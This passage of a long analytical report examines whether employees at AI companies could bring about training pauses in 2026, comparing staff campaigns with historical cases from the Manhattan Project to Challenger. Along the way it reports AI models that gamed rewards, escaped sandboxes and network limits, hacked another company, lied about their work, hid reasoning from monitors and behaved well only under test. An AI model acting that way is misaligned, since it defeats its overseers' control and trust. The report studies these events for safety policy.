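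At the end of September, about four months after the first known confrontation, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, though he kept open the option of donating later. He called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan. The day after the news broke, OpenAI fired the three safety researchers who later accused it of punishing them for speaking out. Whatever the reason for the firings, colleagues considering another campaign had to weigh them alongside this one's success.

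The Slack messages behind Semafor's account can't show what Brockman would have done if his staff had stayed quiet while politicians and the press kept criticising him. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company told her that the pace of its own technology's progress "ultimately drives" its positions.

### What separates success from failure

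| Campaign | Demand | Signatories | Cost to the company of agreeing | Support from executives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Leave one Pentagon contract | About 3,000 | One small contract | Little | Google let the contract expire |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Nearly 1,000 | Military business, and possible retaliation | Anthropic's leaders had already refused | OpenAI made a deal |
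| Google letter, April 2026 | Refuse classified military work | Hundreds | Military business, and possible retaliation | None in public | No public commitment |
| OpenAI political spending, May to September 2026 | Cut ties with a super PAC | No public count | Very little | Lehane also disliked the group's tactics | OpenAI distanced itself; Brockman withheld $25 million |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI | 1,324 by August | Almost nothing | Strong at Anthropic and OpenAI | Two companies endorsed it; no known federal commitment |

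The press covered all of these campaigns, so publicity can't explain why their results differed. A large number of signatures doesn't seem to be decisive either. Nearly 1,000 signatories failed to prevent a Pentagon deal, while the OpenAI employees who opposed Brockman's donations didn't need a public list of names.

A specific demand helps, since staff can see whether the company has met it and keep pressing if it hasn't. But the April letter to Pichai achieved less than the one over Project Maven, though it was about as specific. The clearest difference is how much Google stood to lose by agreeing. In 2018 it only had to let a contract run out. By 2026 a company that refused the Pentagon had reason to expect punishment, and a rival was ready to take its place. Brockman, at the other extreme, saved $25 million by giving in.

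Executive support makes a campaign easier to win, though the Maven protesters succeeded without much of it. Such support also makes it harder to credit the victory to staff. These patterns are only a rough guide, because they come from five cases, several of which involve the same companies and perhaps the same people. We also hear less about campaigns that ended internally without anyone telling a reporter.

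A demand for a pause could be specific enough if it named one model and a clear condition for restarting. A company could much more easily satisfy a demand to "slow down until it is safe" by publishing a reassuring blog post, as OpenAI's staff discovered in June.

The lost time and money are a bigger problem. A halt is technically easy to undo, because engineers can save a partly trained model and resume later. But the company can't recover the lost weeks, and its idle computers still cost money. Executives might agree to halt one project for two weeks, much as Google gave up one contract, but halting all new training for six months would be more like refusing the Pentagon.

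Publicity for a pause would be harder to get than it was in any of the five campaigns. Reporters can write about a donation or a government contract without technical secrets, but the danger that justifies a pause may appear only in confidential test results for an undisclosed model. Employees could campaign openly to delay an announced release, but to campaign against a secret training run, they would have to reveal that it existed, and they might lose their jobs before collecting many signatures.

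Executives are more likely to support a pause if other companies would stop too. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly favoured a coordinated slowdown, so staff who ask for one are asking for something their leaders already say they want. They would get much less help if they asked their own company to stop first. The state lawmakers' proposal suggests a middle option, in which employees ask each developer to join a pacing framework and accept checks on its own training. A company could agree without halting immediately, but it would give up some freedom to break its promise later. The July statement's 1,324 signatures do not show whether the executives who signed it would accept such limits on their own companies. If those executives refused to sign a letter asking for the limits, their staff would have evidence that they would not.

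## The role of staff in the pauses of 2026

OpenAI had already stopped training one of its models when employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic halted much more over the next two months, and some people in the industry credited the statement. The companies' own accounts include enough dates to test this claim, although OpenAI has never said when its best-known pause began.

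### Pauses before the summer

Both companies had interrupted work earlier in the year without a public campaign by staff. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training in February because its Mythos Preview model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for about a month. Staff had been building environments faster than anyone could check them, and they found problems in more than 10% of those in use.

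That month Anthropic's security team also began leading a company-wide effort to improve defences, which took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work.

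OpenAI withdrew its employees' access to the model that had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model kept looking for ways out of the closed environment it ran in. The company added new monitoring and restored limited access some weeks before it described the episode on 20 July.

### What stopped between July and September

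OpenAI later published a timeline of its response to the Hugging Face break-in. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the models' activity, and they soon stopped the hacking test the models were taking. The next day they connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face and blocked the test altogether. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, it was already imposing stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". On 25 July, three days before the statement appeared, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of any models derived from it.

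On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development. The company was already slowing other work. At the Black Hat security conference that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

The two-week training pause, which covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release, became public on 18 August. The company did not reply when asked when the pause had started, according to Shepparton News. Since it was over by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, though it is unclear whether this was the delayed run.

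Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August. In mid-August it had said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. Some of its training had probably already stopped by then, since the halt lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of the month. Employees who worked on the affected training environments would have known, but none appears to have told the public.

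OpenAI halted training again in September. On the 28th it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch it in October. OpenAI still had new products to sell, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

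| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 19 July | The hacking test, and frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with possible internet access | Customer products | Some work fairly quickly, the rest case by case |
| OpenAI, 25 July | Training and use of the model behind the break-in and its derivatives | Work on other models | Only case by case, under restrictions |
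| OpenAI, by 4 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training, tests, customer products | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and tests | No date announced |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Astra training and tests that met them | As each piece of work met the rules |
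| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and training in higher-risk environments | Training in other environments | Tests and most training by 31 August |
| OpenAI, announced 25 September | Training, testing and tool use by its newest models | ChatGPT and access for outside developers | 1 October, except the run that had caused the alarm |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Release cancelled |

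### Incidents and safety thresholds

The dates of the pauses match the incidents most closely. OpenAI stopped the hacking test soon after its own security alert. Its disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its own records. That search uncovered the three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July and led to the pauses that followed. The September halt came after an agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions on the 20th, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

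OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini reported. But eight days later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) listed the delay to frontier training runs among the company's responses to the incident. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI was already planning stricter safeguards and the break-in made them urgent. According to 杨's Chinese news report, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, Altman told reporters that no single event had been decisive and that researchers had gradually found more evidence of misbehaviour in several models.

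OpenAI's safety threshold explains the restrictions on Astra, because the company's framework required it to act on the finding of 7 August. The finding explains the two-week training pause less well, since the pause began at least three days earlier. Executives may have seen worrying test results before the company reached its formal conclusion, but OpenAI hasn't published anything that confirms this.

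Test results seem to have mattered most in the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI did not need a break-in to make this decision. But cancelling an upgrade a few weeks after launching its predecessor is a much smaller sacrifice than halting all new training, so the case is weak evidence of what executives would do if the same tests justified a long pause.

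### Pressure from outside

OpenAI's first halts began before the public knew that the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. Executives may have expected an outcry, but lawmakers weren't yet asking them to stop.

Political pressure grew in August. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the congressman cited both the incidents and the employees' letter to argue for mandatory rules. Staff may therefore have influenced companies indirectly, by giving politicians a respectable source to quote. But he made his statement on 4 August, after the two-week pause had begun.

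Outside pressure is a more plausible cause of the September halt. OpenAI announced the halt on the 25th, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The escape in training had happened five days earlier. If OpenAI thought the escape alone justified a halt, it could have stopped sooner, so embarrassment over the government websites may have hurried the decision. But it may have needed the five days to work out what had happened.

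Washington did not speak with one voice, though. That week President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Whether the employees' statement caused the pauses

The halts of 19 to 25 July are the hardest to attribute to the statement because they came before it. OpenAI's executives knew about the statement beforehand, since the company had helped shape its wording. But OpenAI had also just discovered its models breaking into its own systems, which was reason enough to stop the test.

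The dates make staff influence more plausible for the later pauses. OpenAI's two-week halt probably began between 19 July and 4 August, and the statement appeared in the middle of that period. Anthropic's pauses came after the incidents it disclosed on 30 July, so they probably followed the statement.

When the companies announced these pauses, a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X, "Pacing the frontier success story?" Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that others in the industry also saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter, but noted that the same incidents had prompted the letter. The break-in could therefore have caused both the letter and the pauses, even if the letter had no influence on executives. Anthropic's halts in the spring also suggest that it was willing to interrupt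 training over similar problems without a letter.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was less ready to declare success. He told Nolan that the temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls. His opinion carries some weight because he had a reason to claim the pauses as a victory, having co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, one of the non-profits that helped organise the statement.

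The statement may better explain why the companies publicised their pauses. OpenAI presented its two-week halt as evidence that it was "pacing model development", using the word the signatories had made popular. Anthropic mentioned the letter in its announcement and distinguished a company's decisions to put safety before speed from coordination across the industry. Nolan suggested another motive, that the two companies had begun competing to look more concerned about safety. An executive who wanted to impress regulators, customers or future recruits would have had reason to announce the pauses even without the statement.

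Andrew Freedman's claim that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without its pause is harder to test against dates, because executives could have foreseen those departures at any time. The dates show that the incidents alone could account for most of the pauses, but not whether fear of losing staff made any of them longer.

### Staff decisions before the break-in

Employees also influenced these events through their ordinary work, and some of their decisions delayed a halt. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about related activity. The on-call staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop.

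Another alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take one of the affected systems offline and interrupt the tests. The leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. After repairs, the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within the week.

Some staff had seen important evidence almost two months before OpenAI stopped the model, but the people who might have acted on it either hadn't heard about it or didn't recognise what it meant. This complicates the argument that employees can enforce a promise because they see the danger first. OpenAI has since introduced the 30-minute rule for serious alerts.

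Anthropic found a similar weakness. Its automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the models kept training in those environments. Neither company has suggested that these employees were trying to protect their projects. But a reviewer who doesn't want to delay a colleague's training run may find it easier to believe that an alarm is false, and could weaken a pause this way without opposing it.

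Other staff helped to stop work. In April, Anthropic's security team directed the effort that took product engineers and researchers off their usual projects. At OpenAI, researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Those researchers had more direct influence over that model's release than anyone gained by signing the July statement.

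### The search for resistance

No public account appears to describe employees opposing these halts, moving to a rival because of them or pressing executives to restart early. The people Axios listed in August as having recently left OpenAI had worked on ethics, safety or the company's mission, and were not capability researchers impatient to resume training. Jacob Coxon, who did work on capabilities, left Anthropic in September because he thought the industry was moving too fast.

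This is some evidence that staff will tolerate a short, partial pause after a frightening incident, but very weak evidence about a long one. A six-month pause would last about 13 times as long as OpenAI's two-week halt. A researcher who resented the halt would hardly have had time to interview elsewhere before it ended. If she had considered moving to Anthropic, she might have found some of the training there on hold too.

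Staff could also have resisted without outsiders seeing it. Few would want to complain publicly about security work just after their company's models had broken into another business. But they could have argued privately that their own project was safe enough to resume, and they might well have been right. OpenAI reviewed each workload separately, which gave staff an opportunity to make this argument. An outsider couldn't tell whether a team restarted early because it had finished its repairs or because its manager had pushed harder.

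OpenAI and Anthropic could check their own records for signs of resistance. In the following six months, they could compare resignations from teams whose work had stopped with those from similar teams whose work continued, and count how often managers asked for exceptions to the new rules. If affected capability researchers left for rivals more often even after a two-week pause, executives would have good reason to worry about a longer one. If they didn't, the companies would still need evidence from a longer pause.

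The pauses also ended before most employees had to choose between their company's safety and its position in the race. Condon said OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again, so a later pause may better test how employees would choose. Repeated short halts could wear down people's patience or make pausing a normal part of the work.

### The disputes of November 2026

By November the disagreements inside both companies were about whether to go much further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful models they had built. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, but others weren't convinced and wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

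The sources gave technical reasons for their alarm. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting around safety measures. The most advanced internal models had also sometimes hidden the written reasoning that researchers use to monitor them, or made it misleading.

Employees with direct knowledge of these models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were. The sources were anonymous, so we can't tell how many worked on safety or how senior they were. Even if all of them were employees, they would be only about 0.3% of the two companies' combined staff. The account is good evidence that the dispute exists, but it cannot show how many people want a halt.

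Staff who agree about the danger may also want different responses. One proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies instead of releasing them to the public. Capability researchers could accept this more easily than a halt to training, because their work would continue. Anthropic was already doing something similar with an internal model called Model 2. In August it had no plans to release the model but was using it heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic described this as a normal part of its research and was not slowing development broadly.

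Keeping a model inside the company would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. Anthropic likewise told Mills in its reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It added that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company agreed to stop training new models.

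Staff could find it harder to settle the argument with test results. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in September that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", Wright reported. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly in its tests. A later model that behaved well only under observation could pass the same tests, and worried employees would then have no failed test to support their suspicion.

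Anthropic's employees can quote a recent promise. Shortly after the company listed on the stock market in November, Dario Amodei wrote that it would pace both the training and the deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". This is broader than Anthropic's written policy, which promises a delay only in certain competitive situations. But Amodei did not say what evidence would give the company that confidence or who would judge it. Because he made the promise outside the company's safety framework, an employee who thought he had broken it would have to persuade her colleagues rather than a regulator.

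## Scientists and engineers who tried to stop their own organisations' projects

The arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic are unresolved, but archives and official inquiries show how several older disputes ended. Manhattan Project scientists objected to their government's plans for the atomic bomb. In the 1980s, thousands of academics refused money for American missile defence, and rocket engineers advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger. None of these groups got what they asked for. In 2009, however, NASA delayed a shuttle launch because its engineers had doubts about a valve.

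### Los Alamos after the German threat had gone

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, American intelligence had learned that the German effort had failed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, decided that he no longer had a reason to stay and asked to leave.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled that the laboratory's intelligence chief then produced a thick dossier accusing him of being a spy. It alleged that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented, but the intelligence chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told anyone. He agreed to say that he was worried about his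 wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

*Retrospective*, John Holdren's obituary of Joseph Rotblat, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Because Rotblat stayed silent, his departure lost most of the influence it might have had. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, says in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that when Germany was defeated, he knew of nobody who had left or even suggested leaving. He could not understand why he himself had stayed, except that leaving "simply was not in the air".

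Rotblat asked colleagues about their reasons for staying, before he decided to leave and again many years later. They most often mentioned curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

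The pace of work also left little time for doubt. Los Alamos moved to a six-day week soon after the news about Germany, and Wilson often worked until he nearly collapsed. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist and brother of the laboratory's director, said in the same film that "the machinery had caught us in its trap".

Early in 1945 Wilson tried to start a discussion by putting up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" ("gadget" was the laboratory's name for the bomb). He told the story in *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (1982), published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, warned him that security officers would make trouble, then came to the meeting and dominated it. Oppenheimer argued that the founders of the United Nations, who were about to meet in San Francisco, needed to know that such a weapon was possible. He said that if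 the laboratory stopped, the army might keep the idea secret and diplomats would plan the peace without knowing about it. The scientists accepted this argument and went back to work.

They had found a new reason to finish the bomb within months of losing the old one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had changed his reasoning too. In March 1945 he and a senior War Department official agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to continue (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*). People who start dangerous work because of a rival may therefore continue it after the rival drops out.

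### The Chicago scientists' report and petition

Scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had solved most of their technical problems by 1944. This gave them more time to think than their colleagues at Los Alamos had, but it also meant that a refusal to work would have disrupted the army's work much less.

On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck, asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating it to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make other countries distrust any American proposal for international control. If such control was unlikely anyway, they thought the United States should consider postponing even a demonstration, to delay its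 competitors and lengthen its lead.

They were probably too late, because on 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the president on atomic energy, had already agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, the Chicago laboratory's director, forwarded the report to the secretary of war with a covering note that played it down. Compton also sat on the panel of four scientists that advised the committee. Within days the four wrote, in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

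Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had helped start the American bomb effort, then tried to reach President Truman directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the detailed terms of surrender and had still refused. He and 69 colleagues in Chicago, ranging from an assistant director of the laboratory to a technician, signed the final version, dated 17 July.

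The army controlled who could sign Szilard's petition and who could read it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how the petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge, a Manhattan Project site in Tennessee, until military authorities stopped it, saying it revealed that the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it. Many other workers could not have signed because secrecy rules kept them from knowing they were building a bomb. Groves held the petition until August, when an assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

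A more united staff might have been harder to ignore. Compton asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists in July 1945, and *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported the votes of 150 people.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender | 69 | 46% |
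| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it | 3 | 2% |

Franck and Groves could both have cited the results. Of those who voted, 83% wanted some kind of demonstration before or instead of full use, but 61% chose an option that began with military action in Japan. The ballot did not define a "military demonstration", and only 13% wanted to rule out using the bomb in the war.

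Few signers of Szilard's petition went on working on weapons after the war. Many could not get security clearance, while others still objected to the work. Officials drew up lists that classed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with these details, concluded that officials had probably used the lists for retaliation.

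### Refusing to work on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. *Discursive Choices*, a history of the academic boycott of SDI, points out that it was mainly a research programme. It therefore needed researchers long before factories.

David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the US military for years, agreed in 1985 to join a panel on the computing that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would require. The panel paid $1,000 a day, according to *SDI* (Parnas, 1988). He resigned on 28 June, within weeks of the invitation, and submitted eight short essays on why nobody could trust the software.

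Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that programmers would have to write the system's software without knowing what weapons and decoys it would face. They could not test it under realistic conditions, and a battle would be over before they could fix a mistake. One wrong instruction can make a large program fail completely, so programmers cannot rely, as bridge designers can, on small changes having small effects. He concluded that even if the software worked, nobody could be confident of it beforehand.

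Parnas was the first scientist known to have quit the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) after it hired him, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. Others on the panel thought he had given up too soon on problems they were there to solve. By February 1986 an outside panel, the Eastport Study Group, had given a more favourable opinion of the programme in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986). Parnas had direct access to the people running SDI, but they could find other experts who disagreed with him.

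In mid-June 1985, two physicists at Cornell, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, began a boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) by circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as Physics Today reported. According to a version of the pledge reproduced by the American Physical Society, taking the money would lend a university's good name to a dubious programme and help the programme win support in Congress.

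*APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, in Physics Today, reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. A press report quoted on a web page about UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985) put the total at nearly 7,000 in October 1986, including almost 60% of the faculty in 20 leading physics departments.

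Scientists at government and industrial laboratories mostly chose a milder protest. Professors could refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and keep their jobs, but laboratory scientists seldom controlled where their funding came from, so for some of them a pledge to refuse it would have meant promising to resign. In an open letter to Congress, Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) asked only that SDI remain exploratory research until Congress had compared it with the alternatives, and that this be done before the programme's momentum made it irreversible.

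The programme's managers thought they could do without the professors. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to SDI's director, told Physics Today that little of SDI's research was basic science and that few people in the wider technical and engineering communities had signed. SDI had received about 3,000 inquiries from scientists after a recruitment drive in spring 1985.

Opponents of SDI also disagreed about the boycott. Jack Ruina shared the boycotters' worries about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he warned against pressuring colleagues who wanted to work on it. In a random survey of 549 members of the American Physical Society, respondents opposed deploying SDI systems by 62% to 23%, but favoured basic laboratory research on them, which the pledge ruled out, by 77% to 21%.

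SDI continued until 1993 and cost more than $30 billion, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. That May the defence secretary, Les Aspin, announced the end of the Star Wars era, renamed the organisation and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. In *SMDC History*, the army historian Lang (2018) attributes the change to the collapse of the Soviet Union. Spring (1993) argued in *Aspin's "Star Wars" Deception* that Aspin had changed little but the name, and the successor Missile Defense Agency later tested and fielded missile defences. The boycott may have helped sceptics in Congress, which limited SDI's budget in 1987, but it did not stop the programme.

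### The night before Challenger

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, came much closer to stopping a launch. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the loss of Challenger, described their attempt in its June 1986 report.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster. Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to seal a gap, so burning gas could leak through the joint. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, had warned his managers in July 1985 that a failure could kill the crew. The same month NASA made the O-ring problem a formal constraint on launching, but an official waived it for each flight that followed.

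On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the morning, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, explained the danger, and Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C). The O-rings had been at that temperature on the coldest previous launch, which also had the worst leak.

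NASA's booster managers attacked the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by standing by its recommendation.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again, and no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept objecting and would not sign the approval, so a vice president in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds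 after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

The commission found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". The NASA officials who gave final approval had not heard about the argument. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas in earlier reviews the people who wanted to fly had to prove it was safe.

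The engineers also presented their evidence badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, one of which was in warm weather, so temperature seemed to matter little. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with only three of 20 at 66°F or above. Thiokol and NASA had these figures before the launch, but nobody had put them together.

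After Boisjoly and McDonald testified, Thiokol moved them off their normal duties. The commission's chairman, William Rogers, publicly criticised the company, and McDonald later led the redesign of the boosters. Boisjoly felt shunned by managers and colleagues. He went on sick leave that July, never returned to his job and later sued Thiokol without success.

### A launch that engineers delayed

After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, NASA gave its engineering and safety offices more independence from the managers responsible for the launch schedule. If these offices would not endorse a flight, the disagreement went to more senior officials.

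The new arrangement faced a good test in 2009. During a launch the previous November, a piece had broken off a valve that helps keep the shuttle's fuel tank pressurised, and a larger fragment might rupture a pipe. NASA had planned to launch the next shuttle, Discovery, on 12 February. Some managers thought the risk was acceptable, but engineering and safety staff were not convinced that anyone understood it. On 20 February, after a review lasting more than 12 hours, William Gerstenmaier, the official in charge of human spaceflight, postponed the launch without setting a new date.

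Engineers used the time to run more tests and develop a better way to find small cracks in the valves. They cleared the flight on 6 March, and Discovery launched safely on the 15th, about a month late. Gerstenmaier made the decision, so the staff had no veto, but they had still delayed the launch. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety had refused to endorse another flight because of loose foam on the fuel tank. The agency's administrator overruled them, and that shuttle also returned safely.

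Some industries give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a task that seems dangerous without a manager's permission. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives some of its staff a similar power over a single activity. But workers have to be willing to use such authority. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had it on 20 April 2010, when an explosion killed 11 people. Federal investigators named the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause.

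### What distinguished the successful case

| Case | Access to decision-makers | Formal power to halt | Unity | Replacements | Rival thought to be ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Through Compton and Groves, who opposed them | None | Chicago staff divided over how to use the bomb; Los Alamos kept working | The project could spare one physicist, and Chicago's main work was done | Germany, until late 1944 |
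| Missile defence, 1985–86 | Direct for Parnas; through Congress for others | None | Most physicists opposed deployment but not research | Other experts, companies and laboratories | The Soviet Union, according to supporters |
| Challenger, 1986 | NASA's booster managers, but not its top officials | Thiokol could withhold approval; its engineers could not | No engineer argued for launching | Not needed, as the boosters were ready | None |
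| Discovery, 2009 | Direct, at the final review | Could withhold endorsement, subject to senior officials | Divided at first | Hard to find quickly for the valve analysis | None |

Formal power seems to have mattered most. Thiokol's engineers were more united than NASA's were in 2009, but they needed their managers to repeat their objection. Access alone was not enough, since Parnas could speak directly to the people running SDI but changed nothing.

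The two shuttle cases are the best comparison because they are the most alike. But the valve had visibly broken on the previous flight, and everyone at the 2009 review knew what had happened to Challenger and Columbia. Memories of those accidents may have influenced the review's outcome as much as the new rules did.

Most of the opponents had little work left that they could refuse to do. Thiokol had delivered its boosters by the night of the teleconference, and the Chicago laboratory had already finished most of its part of the bomb. In 2009, by contrast, managers needed the engineers who had doubts to show that the valves were safe.

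The successful request was also the smallest. Gerstenmaier had to accept a delay of a few weeks, whereas the boycott's organisers wanted the government to abandon a programme costing billions. NASA may have found it easier to wait because it had no rival, but it had none in 1986 either, when it went ahead with the launch.

### Why the record favours failures

Historians know about Boisjoly's warning because seven people died and a commission questioned those involved. If Thiokol's managers had supported him, NASA would probably have launched on a warmer day. Few people outside the company would have learned his name, and some colleagues might have thought he had delayed a launch for nothing.

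Suppose engineers object to 100 launches and managers postpone 90 of them. One of the other ten ends in disaster, and investigators publish a report on it. Someone who read only that report would conclude that managers ignore their engineers, although these managers had listened nine times out of ten.

Some failed objections are also little known. The officials who objected in 2006 were overruled, but their case is much less famous than Boisjoly's because the shuttle returned safely. The army kept the Franck Report secret for years, and Rotblat agreed to give a false reason for leaving. The few recorded successes may be unusual too, since organisations have good reason to publicise decisions that make them look careful. Google's decision to give up Project Maven became public partly because its employees had protested publicly.

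A fairer sample would draw from all of an organisation's safety reviews, not just those before disasters. Researchers could pick launches at random from NASA's files, note who objected and count how often managers delayed the launch. They would still miss people who kept quiet because they expected to be overruled.

### Comparisons with AI companies

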